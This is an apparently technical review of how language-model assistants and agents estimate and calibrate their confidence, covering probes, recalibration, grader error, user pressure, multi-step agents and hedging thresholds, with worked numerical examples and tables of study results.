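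Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, whereas fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for personal data were affected most and probes for refusals least. The information was usually still in the activations but in a different direction, so retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. In a further test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 damaged cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

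These probes did not predict whether answers were right, so the exact rates may not apply to confidence scores. But there is no obvious reason for correctness probes to be safer, so a builder should retest them after every fine-tuning. A second language model that reads only text avoids shifting activations, but its scores can still become outdated. If an update raises the answering model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, an estimator trained on the old answers will probably give scores that are too low.

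### How well probes carry over to other questions

A probe can also fail when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on trivia and tested them on other factual questions. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

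One possible reason is that the probe learns shortcuts. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer, for example, it can do well on that set by detecting length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers got each word equally often, so length alone did not predict the label. The new probe did better than the ordinary one in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. On PopQA its AUROC for Gemma was 0.65, higher than the ordinary probe's but still low. The two probes also read activations at different words, so the new labels may not explain the whole gain.

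Other results range from good transfer to none:

- *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict success from the question alone. Probes trained on trivia carried over to several other datasets but not to arithmetic problems.
- In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe that predicted the outcome of a model's check on its own answer kept an AUROC of 0.93 when moved from a sentence-comparison task to trivia. In the other direction, AUROC was only 0.59.
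- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a constant guess. On new datasets, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of that advantage, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks rely on largely different features, and that combining several probes did not work reliably on new tasks. Transfer depends on the model, the task and even the direction of transfer, so a builder cannot assume that a probe that works on a public dataset will work on users' questions.

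### Recalibration on a small example

There are two common ways to recalibrate scores. Suppose a system gives 40 answers, ten at each of four scores, and 20 of the answers are right. The table shows how each method changes the scores.

| Original score | Right out of ten | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
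| 0.80 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

**Temperature scaling** converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number $T$, and converts the result back:

$$q' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. For these 40 answers, the $T$ that minimizes the logarithmic penalty is about 4.2. The score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and dividing by 4.2 gives 0.70, which converts to a new score of 0.67. ECE falls from 0.26 to 0.15. It cannot fall much further, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, and answers with a score of 0.60 were right only 30% of the time.

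**Isotonic regression** replaces each score with the share of right answers at that score, but never gives a higher original score a lower new one. Here 0.70 was right five times and 0.80 only four times, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 9/20 = 0.45. ECE falls to 0, but only because the correction is tested on the same 40 answers it was fitted to. With so few answers, isotonic regression also fits their chance variation, so a builder needs more data for it than for temperature scaling and has to test it on other answers.

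In this example, AUROC stays at 0.68 with temperature scaling, which preserves the order of the scores, and rises to 0.69 with isotonic regression because of the merged groups.

### What correction cannot supply

Jiang and colleagues also used isotonic regression to lower the ECE of gpt-oss-120b's scores from 0.278 to 0.008. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.142. With groups of equal size instead of equal width, the isotonic figure was 0.028–0.047, still a large improvement. The Brier score fell from 0.302 to 0.208. Giving every answer the overall success rate of 52% would have produced a Brier score of 0.250, which is better than the original scores achieved but worse than the corrected ones.

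Before the correction, 75% of the answers scored at least 0.7, but only 59% of those were right. Afterwards, 14% scored at least 0.7, and 91% of those were right. An assistant would then have some justification for stating these answers plainly, but it would have to hedge or look up the other 86%.

For Gemma 4 31B, whose scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, isotonic regression still brought the ECE down to 0.001 on mathematics and 0.008 on biology. Jiang and colleagues also tested a system in which several copies of the model propose answers and the system selects the answer with the highest original confidence. On mathematics, it selected a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 47% for a random choice among the valid answers. On biology, the figures were 40% and 46%.

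A builder should therefore check AUROC before recalibrating. If it is close to 0.5, the system needs a different source of scores or further training. If it is well above 0.5, recalibrating on a few hundred graded answers from real use is the easiest thing to try first.

### The options compared

| Option | Access needed | Cost | Labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sampled targets | model weights | 10–50 samples per training question, plus fine-tuning | an answer key for the training questions | can change answers, and scores depend on the mix of targets |
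| ConfTuner | model weights | minutes of training for small models | about 2,000 graded answers | weaker on unfamiliar questions, small accuracy losses |
| Second language model | text only | training, plus an extra model call per answer | thousands of graded answers | limited by its own knowledge, outdated after updates |
| Probe | activations | almost nothing per answer | graded answers from the intended use | unreliable on new tasks and after fine-tuning |
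| Recalibration | scores only | almost nothing | a few hundred graded answers from the intended use | cannot add discrimination |

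## Where trained confidence fails in a real assistant

Most of the experiments described so far tested scores on single questions with one checkable answer. People also ask assistants for long explanations and for advice that no answer key covers, argue with the replies, and hand over tasks that take dozens of steps. Developers also keep changing the assistant. Any of these conditions can make scores misleading in use, even if they did well in testing.

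### New subjects and other languages

Distribution shift, where users' questions differ from those a system was trained or tuned on, can make its confidence scores less reliable. The new questions may be harder or easier, and confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The cues the model relied on may also stop working. For example, learning to give low confidence on questions about obscure names teaches a model little about when its arithmetic is likely to be wrong. RLCR's scores were much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

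Confidence scores are sometimes better on unfamiliar questions. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained small models to search Wikipedia, answer and state their confidence, with a reward for calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.24 and 0.33 on new questions from the two training datasets, and 0.15 on SimpleQA Verified, a dataset it had not trained on. AUROC was also higher on SimpleQA Verified, at 0.84 compared with 0.64. A model without calibration training also had its best AUROC on that dataset, so right and wrong answers there were probably easier to tell apart to begin with. Builders have to measure how much worse the scores get on new questions, because they can't predict it from how unfamiliar the questions look.

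The same confidence score can work for one task and fail for another. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of three small models by the gap in probability between their top two options, then tested whether low scores identified the questions that a larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.71 for sorting texts by topic and 0.61 for reading comprehension, but 0.51 for knowledge and reasoning questions, where the small models were often confident and wrong.

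The best confidence score to use can also depend on the question format. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that token probabilities were the best-calibrated score on multiple-choice questions. Without the options, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for a score based on the hedges in the model's answer. Few users give an assistant a list of options, so a developer who relies on a multiple-choice test could choose the wrong score.

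In the main part of their study, the researchers gave 23 open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. ECE was lowest in English, and the difference was significant for every language except French. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, but language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. All seven languages have plenty of text to train on, so the gap may be wider for languages with less.

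With one threshold for everyone, these differences affect users unequally. Hossen and colleagues pooled the same questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and sent the ones with the lowest confidence to the larger model. The share sent on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. An assistant that hedges below a threshold could therefore hedge far more often for speakers of one language than for speakers of another who ask the same things. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, but it does not guarantee equal accuracy across languages.

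Builders can also recalibrate the scores separately for each language, if they have enough graded answers in each. *Beyond the Final Layer* proposes another partial remedy, taking the confidence from a model's intermediate layers instead of its last one. This requires access to the model's internals.

### Answers with many claims

Suppose an assistant writes a biography containing twenty claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Any single score for the whole biography would mislead users. A score of 0.95 hides that there is probably at least one mistake, while 0.36 makes the biography look mostly wrong, although on average nineteen of its claims are right.

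Claims in one response are rarely independent. If the assistant has confused two people with the same name, most of a biography will be wrong at once. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 95%. The chance that all 20 are right could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the errors cluster. The expected number of errors is still one, so the scores for individual claims remain meaningful even when nobody knows how the errors are related.

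A system can produce such scores by having a second model split the response into separate claims and score each one. This is precise but slow. Having the assistant score each sentence as it writes is simpler, although a sentence can contain both a right claim and a wrong one. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A grader checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia and rates its factuality on the same scale. The model then receives a logarithmic reward for matching the grader's score, with a severe penalty for being confidently wrong.

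They used two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes new responses during training and a copy of the model grades them. In DPO, it learns from prepared pairs of responses with the same text, one with the grader's scores and the other with random wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when every method scored the same fixed text. The training topics came from WildHallucinations, a set of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. The biographies and PopQA were not part of the training. Rank correlation measures how well the scores order the sentences by factuality, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. The ECE here is a version that allows for partly correct sentences.

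| Method | ECE, WildHallucinations | Rank correlation | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation | ECE, PopQA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| Agreement among sampled responses | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 | 0.259 | 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
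| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

The untrained model had a low ECE on WildHallucinations but barely distinguished true sentences from false ones, much like the flat system from the first section. LoVeC was far better calibrated than agreement among samples but only slightly better at ordering the sentences, so recalibrating the agreement scores might have closed much of the gap. Speed is a stronger argument for LoVeC, which needs no extra samples and ran 20 times faster. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about five points, so each catches errors the other misses.

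Calibration also held up fairly well when the model wrote its own text. The GRPO version had an ECE of 0.08 on WildHallucinations and 0.11 on the biographies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the text did not become shorter or less factually accurate. This matters because a model could earn an easy reward by writing only obvious sentences.

Because each confidence score applies to a sentence in the response, the scores don't show users what the response leaves out, such as a drug interaction missing from an otherwise correct list.

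### Conversations and pressure from users

If a user replies "Are you sure? I'm fairly certain it's Sydney", the assistant has to decide whether to change its answer, and its score should reflect how likely the new answer is to be right. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by sending a randomly chosen persuasive message after each reply until the model changed its answer. The table shows the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before any challenge and after one.

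| Source of the score | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.22 |
| MTCal, a trained probe | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.06 |

The model became more overconfident. It abandoned right answers much more often than it corrected wrong ones, and its confidence often rose when it abandoned a right answer. Of the conversations in which confidence increased, 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one. An assistant that relied on the score would state these new errors more firmly than the right answers they replaced.

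A likely cause is that a token probability measures how well a word fits everything before it, including the user's message. Once the user has insisted on Sydney, "Sydney" is a likely next word, whatever the model knew about Australia. The study supports this explanation with a comparison in which the researchers scored the latest answer against only the original question, without the conversation in between. Llama's ECE on trivia then stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 for five turns.

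That suggests an easy remedy of rescoring a changed answer outside the conversation, but this also removes any real evidence the user has supplied. The study tested only attempts at persuasion, so it doesn't show how scores change after an ordinary follow-up question or when the user is right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose MTCal, a remedy that keeps the conversation history. It is a probe that learns how accurate answers with similar confidence were at the same turn. After training on trivia alone, it worked nearly as well on the other two datasets. The improvement looks smaller by Brier score, which fell from 0.222 to 0.200 on Llama's trivia conversations. The method gives only one score per reply, however many claims the reply contains.

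### Tasks without an answer key

Training a confidence score requires a grader to mark answers right or wrong. For a school mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with a key. For most of what people ask an assistant, the grader is another model, a set of tests or a person with limited time, and it makes mistakes. The model therefore learns to estimate the chance that the grader will mark an answer right, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right.

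Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the grader passes all of those plus a tenth of the wrong ones. It passes 60% + 4% = 64% of the answers. A model trained with RLCR earns the most by predicting what the grader will do, so it learns to state 0.64. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in reinforcement learning, defines two error rates that give the general formula. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects, and $p$ the true chance of being right, the model learns to state

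$$s = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+$$

Lenient grading inflates confidence most for answers that are unlikely to be right. If the grader marks 10% of wrong answers as correct ($\rho^+ = 0.1$) and never marks a correct answer as wrong ($\rho^- = 0$), an answer with a true chance of 0.9 gets a confidence score of 0.91, while one with a true chance of 0.2 gets 0.28.

Real graders can be much worse. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that three kinds of grader catch. The second column below follows from its figures. The last two columns apply the formula, assuming the grader rejects no right answers.

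| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Learned score if the true chance is 0.6 | Learned score if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programming problems | 9–18% | 0.64–0.67 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Constraint checks on logic puzzles | 44–65% | 0.78–0.86 | 0.55–0.72 |
| A model checking its own answers to olympiad problems | 87–91% | 0.95–0.96 | 0.90–0.93 |

If a builder used the self-checking model as the grader, nearly every answer would score above 0.9, so an assistant with a 0.9 threshold would state almost everything plainly.

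The usual tests would not reveal the problem. If the builder also measures ECE with the same grader, the inflated scores look perfectly calibrated. Task performance gives little warning either, because a model can learn a task well from a grader that is far too lenient for training confidence. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned to program from deliberately corrupted grades. With a $\rho^-$ of 5%, its best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878 when the share of wrong programs that passed was raised from 5% to 50%.

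If the error rates are known, a builder can solve the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{s-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

For the score of 0.64, the correction gives (0.64 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.6. To estimate the error rates, people have to carefully check a sample of the grader's verdicts. The correction is also unreliable when the grader is poor. If the grader passes 89% of wrong answers, the divisor is 0.11, so an error of 0.02 in the score becomes an error of 0.18 in the result. The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but a grader probably passes more of the plausible ones, which are also the most likely to fool a user.

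LoVeC's results depend on a grader too. GPT-4o scored factuality in the tests and in the main version of the DPO training, so an ECE of 0.017 means close agreement with GPT-4o's scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had people check the grading. They also limited the method to factual accuracy because graders can judge it more objectively than qualities such as creativity.

Advice is hard to score even when graders make no mistakes. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city. A developer can have people grade such replies and train the assistant to predict the grades. A score of 0.8 then means that graders would approve of the advice 80% of the time, not that the move has an 80% chance of working out. Nobody will ever see how the rejected option would have gone. The assistant can still score the factual claims behind its advice, such as typical rents in the new city or the notice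 period in the current contract. A poem or a wedding speech has no right answer, so the assistant shouldn't give a confidence score for it.

### Agents and their tools

An agent carries out a task by searching, running programs, editing files or using other tools, often over dozens of steps. Its confidence score has to account for everything that could go wrong before the task is finished, including a misleading web page or a failed tool.

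In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult changes to real software. Other agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished change.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
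|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents' estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly less well after they saw the finished work than before, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

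Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the prompt only lowered all the estimates, and ordinary recalibration worked better, with an ECE of 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated scores mostly stay close to the average success rate of 35%, so they are rarely high enough for someone to safely accept a change without review. All three companies have since released newer models, so the gap may have changed.

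The kind of tool also affects confidence. Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them, looking only at questions it got wrong in all three conditions. On Natural Questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 for the model trained to search. On 2024 competition mathematics, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 for the model trained to run code. They explain that a program with a mistake often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as a sign that its answer is right. Even 0.87 is far too high for wrong answers, so running code reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

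Calibration rewards help here as well, but RLCR cut the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter search agent on Natural Questions from 43% to 22%. RLCR gives little reward for trying a hard question. An answer with a 0.2 chance of being right and an honest confidence score earns only 0.04 on average, barely more than a deliberate failure. Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. If its two calibration terms have equal weight, this is the same as RLCR with a smaller Brier penalty. Halving the penalty would raise the average reward for the same attempt to 0.12. With the new reward, accuracy recovered to 46%. ECE was 0.30, which is better than the 0.53 without calibration training but worse than the 0.09 with RLCR. The trained agents also remained better calibrated than the originals when they searched the live web instead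 of a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

### From single steps to whole runs

Multiplying the confidence scores of an agent's steps can give the wrong score for the whole run, even if every step's score is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. Each step deserves a score of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, the run never succeeds. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, they found that successful steps tend to occur together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the run's success rate.

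Other simple ways to combine the confidence scores from an agent's steps also leave large calibration errors. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared three of them for ReAct, a standard design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 when the last step's confidence was used for the whole run, 0.29 for the average across steps and 0.26 for the lowest. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates a run's chance of success from the token probabilities of all its steps, because the final action may look fine even after an early mistake.

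Another option is to train the agent to predict at each step how the run will end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step, and a Brier reward scored each stated confidence against the final result of that attempt. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

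Much of that drop came from learning that failure is common. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, they contained only 5.7% of all steps, because failed attempts have more steps. An agent that always stated a confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE of about 0. But discrimination in the first three steps improved, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognizing which tasks the agent will fail, and recognizing which attempt at the same task is going wrong. Training helped the agent recognize difficult tasks sooner, but it didn't reliably improve the agent's ability to tell apart attempts at the same task, where AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. In TextWorld, another text game, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing attempts in the first few steps. On current evidence,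 such scores are more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person at the outset than for deciding when to interrupt a run.

Evaluations should also compare these scores with a simple baseline, the step number. The longer a run continues, the more likely it is to fail, so the step number alone predicts the outcome fairly well. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number did. They also found that a single ECE for all steps can hide overconfidence late in a run, and they recommend measuring calibration separately at several points.

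### Updates, new prompts and routers

A confidence score is fitted to one model, one set of instructions, and one mix of questions. Developers change all three, sometimes in ways users can't see.

Changing the prompt alone can make calibration much worse. Terranova and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the option letter it chose. ECE averaged 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt also asked the model to word its answer with suitable doubt. A builder who adds a line about tone to the system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before every conversation, should check the scores again.

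Further training can reverse the meaning of a score. Before Hathidara trained the agent on recorded runs, its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Afterwards, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, which means they tended to be higher in runs that failed. A monitor that still used them to predict success would have done worse than guessing.

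Switching to another company's model is even riskier. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made after the work were too high by 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. If a builder subtracted 38 points from GPT's estimates and kept the same correction after switching to Gemini, the corrected estimates would still be 17 points too high on average.

A router, which decides which model answers each question, can spoil calibration while every model stays the same. Suppose a model was right on 60% of questions when the builder calibrated its scores. A new router now sends the easy questions elsewhere, and the model is right on only 40% of the rest. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same issue for predictors that developers move from one agent system to another, and points to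 research on correcting for changed success rates. If the scores still separate right from wrong answers in the same way, the correction multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new success odds to the old:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{0.4/0.6}{0.6/0.4}$$

A score of 0.8 has odds of 4. The correction lowers the odds to 1.78, which gives a score of 0.64. The builder only has to estimate the new success rate, which takes far fewer graded answers than a complete recalibration. But the correction assumes that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as they did before. That is a strong assumption here, because the remaining questions are harder.

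Regular checks need several hundred graded answers with scores around 0.9 to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% from chance. If 90% of such answers are right, the accuracy measured on a sample of 100 will typically be off by 3 percentage points through chance alone, and often by more. A builder can rerun a fixed set of graded questions after every change to the model or prompt, but can detect a change in what users ask only by using fresh questions from real use.

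### What better training could remove

Several of these failures look like gaps in training. A small probe greatly improved calibration under user pressure, and search agents became less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence. Graded answers in more languages should narrow the gap with English, but they cost money to produce. The researchers tested most of these remedies on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the largest assistants would gain.

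Other limits come from the task. Training can't create a right answer to a question of taste, or make one number a useful description of twenty claims. A model also can't tell by examining itself whether a website will be down tomorrow, and Lin and colleagues make the same point about tools and changing environments in general. Scores can still be calibrated despite such failures. If a booking site fails on one request in ten, a score can allow for that, but the failure rate has to come from the builder's records of past requests.

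## Turning a score into an action and a sentence

A confidence score helps users only if it changes what the assistant does or writes. The message policy makes that change, and a builder can set it up as five steps:

1. Take the confidence score for the answer, or one score per claim if the answer contains several.
2. Estimate the stakes, which are the harm a wrong answer would do and the cost of hedging a right one.
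3. Choose an action: answer plainly, hedge, look up the answer, ask the user a question, or decline.
4. Choose the words.
5. Check that the words express about as much confidence as the score.

A confidence score doesn't measure the stakes, so a builder has to determine them another way. The builder can set them for a whole product, such as a quiz game or a tax helper, or have a model estimate them from the topic and what the user has written. For example, the stakes are fairly clear when a user asks how much paracetamol a two-year-old can have.

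### The threshold for hedging

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. If it is wrong, a hedge prevents an average harm of $h$, because some users will check the answer. If it is right, the hedge has a cost $c$, because some users will waste time checking or will ignore good information. Hedging is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,h > p\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{h}{h+c}$$

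Suppose a hedge prevents a harm of $h = 5$ when the answer is wrong and loses $c = 1$ in usefulness when the answer is right. The assistant should then hedge when its confidence is below 5/6, or about 0.83. In a pub quiz, a hedge might prevent a harm of only 0.5 for the same loss, which lowers the threshold to 0.33. Only the ratio of $h$ to $c$ matters, so the builder doesn't have to express either in money. At a threshold of $t$, this ratio is $t/(1-t)$, which is also the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers on tests.

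In the formula, $h$ is only the harm that the hedge prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm the error does. If an error does 20 units of harm and a hedge leads one user in four to catch it, $h$ is 5. If nobody heeds hedges, $h$ is 0 and hedging is never worthwhile. The right threshold therefore depends on how users react to hedges, which the next section covers.

Rough estimates of the stakes are good enough for many answers. If the true value of $h$ is 10 instead of 5, the threshold should be 0.91, and if it is 2.5, the threshold should be 0.71. Misjudging the harm by a factor of two therefore moves the threshold by about 0.1.

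### How much a calibration error matters

Suppose the threshold for stating an answer plainly is 0.83 and every score is 0.15 too high. An answer with a true probability of 0.75 gets a score of 0.90, so the assistant states it plainly when it should hedge. An answer with a true probability of 0.50 gets a score of 0.65, so the assistant still hedges, as it should. The error changes the action only for answers with a true probability between 0.68 and 0.83. If every score is 0.15 too low, the error changes the action only for answers with a true probability between 0.83 and 0.98.

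Even when the action changes, the loss is limited. The expected benefit of hedging can be written in terms of the threshold $t$:

$$(1-p)\,h - p\,c = (h+c)(t-p)$$

With $h = 5$ and $c = 1$, leaving the answer with a probability of 0.75 unhedged loses 6 × 0.083, or 0.5. A calibration error of 0.15 can cause a loss of at most 6 × 0.15, or 0.9, per answer, compared with at most 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.23, in the pub quiz.

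The total loss depends on how many answers have scores near the threshold. Guo and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B as described earlier, grouped 500 questions by the trained model's stated confidence. The largest group had 182 questions with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The average score was 0.6, but only 38% of the answers were right. That error is bigger than 0.15, but it doesn't change what the assistant should do at a threshold of 0.83 or 0.33, because 0.6 and 0.38 are on the same side of both. At a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would state all 182 answers plainly when it should hedge them.

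The 57 questions with scores of 0.9 and above had a smaller calibration error, but it matters more at a threshold of 0.83. The assistant would state these answers plainly, when it should hedge them because only 78% were right. A builder should therefore check calibration near the thresholds the assistant uses, and can worry less about an overall figure such as ECE.

The hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones) also remained after training. On TriviaQA, the trained model got 68% of the answers right, but its average confidence works out at about 48%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it got 28% right with an average confidence of about 44%. An assistant that hedged every answer scoring below 0.6 would hedge far too many of its trivia answers.

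### When to look up, ask or decline

The builder can choose among other actions in the same way, by estimating the expected harm of each and taking the one with the least. In an invented example, a wrong answer does 10 units of harm, hedging it prevents 5 of them, and hedging a right answer does 1 unit. A search does 0.5 units of harm through delay and gives the right answer 95% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1. Declining does 4 units of harm because it leaves the user without an answer.

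| Chance of being right | Answer plainly | Hedge | Look up | Decline | Best with search | Best without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | answer plainly | answer plainly |
| 0.87 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | look up | answer plainly |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | look up | hedge |
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | look up | decline |

With a search tool, the assistant should look up every answer with a confidence score below 0.9. Without one, it should hedge answers that score between 0.25 and 0.83 and decline to answer when the score is below 0.25. Declining makes sense only when the answer is probably wrong and a hedged wrong answer would still do a lot of harm.

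The table is based on the optimistic assumption that a search is equally reliable for every question. When Guo and colleagues had an untrained model search for every question, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 43.0%. Irrelevant search results can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so searching when the model could already answer correctly adds a risk of error as well as a delay.

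Asking a clarifying question helps only if the user's question has more than one reading. To check, the assistant can write out each reading and score an answer to it. If the original question scores 0.55 but each reading scores 0.9, the assistant should ask which one the user meant. If every score is low, a clarifying question would only waste the user's time.

### A signal during reasoning or after the answer

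Guo and colleagues compared the two signals from the first section. One model, trained with the same reward as RLCR, stated a confidence score at the end of its response. The other wrote a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact.

The marker model earned 5 points for a right answer without a marker and 3.5 for a right answer with one. A wrong answer earned 0 points with a marker and lost 2 without one. The model also lost points for using more than two markers. Adding a marker gains 2 points if the answer is wrong and loses 1.5 if it is right, so by the formula for hedging, it raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

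An earlier version of the reward gave 5, 1, 0 and −1 points, which implies a threshold of 0.2. On 1,100 new questions, the model trained with that version marked 61% of its wrong answers and about 16% of its right ones. The model trained with the final version marked 76% and about 36%. A builder can therefore adjust how often the marker appears by changing the rewards, but catching more errors also means marking more right answers. Markers on right answers do little harm if each one triggers a quick search, but if each one led to a hedge, users of the final version would see hedges on more than a third of the right answers.

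The researchers then tested both signals as search triggers on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Each system answered, searched once if the signal triggered a search, and then answered again.

| System | Right answers | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never searches | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always searches | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method for deciding when to search | 32.7% | 76.8% |
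| Trained to state a score at the end | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained to write a marker while reasoning | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Better timing of searches cannot explain all of this improvement. On Natural Questions, the model with the score answered 52.4% of the questions correctly while searching for only a quarter of them. The untrained model got 29.2% without searching and 25.4% when it always searched. Training must have improved the answers too, or at least their format. In a separate test, the untrained model wrote a proper answer line in 59% of its responses when asked to use the marker, while the trained model did so in nearly all of its responses.

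The comparison between the two trained signals, the score and the marker, is more informative. They led to almost the same accuracy, but using the score took fewer searches. However, the search came only after the first answer, so this test did not use the marker's main advantage. A fairer test would interrupt the reasoning at the marker, search, and let the model continue.

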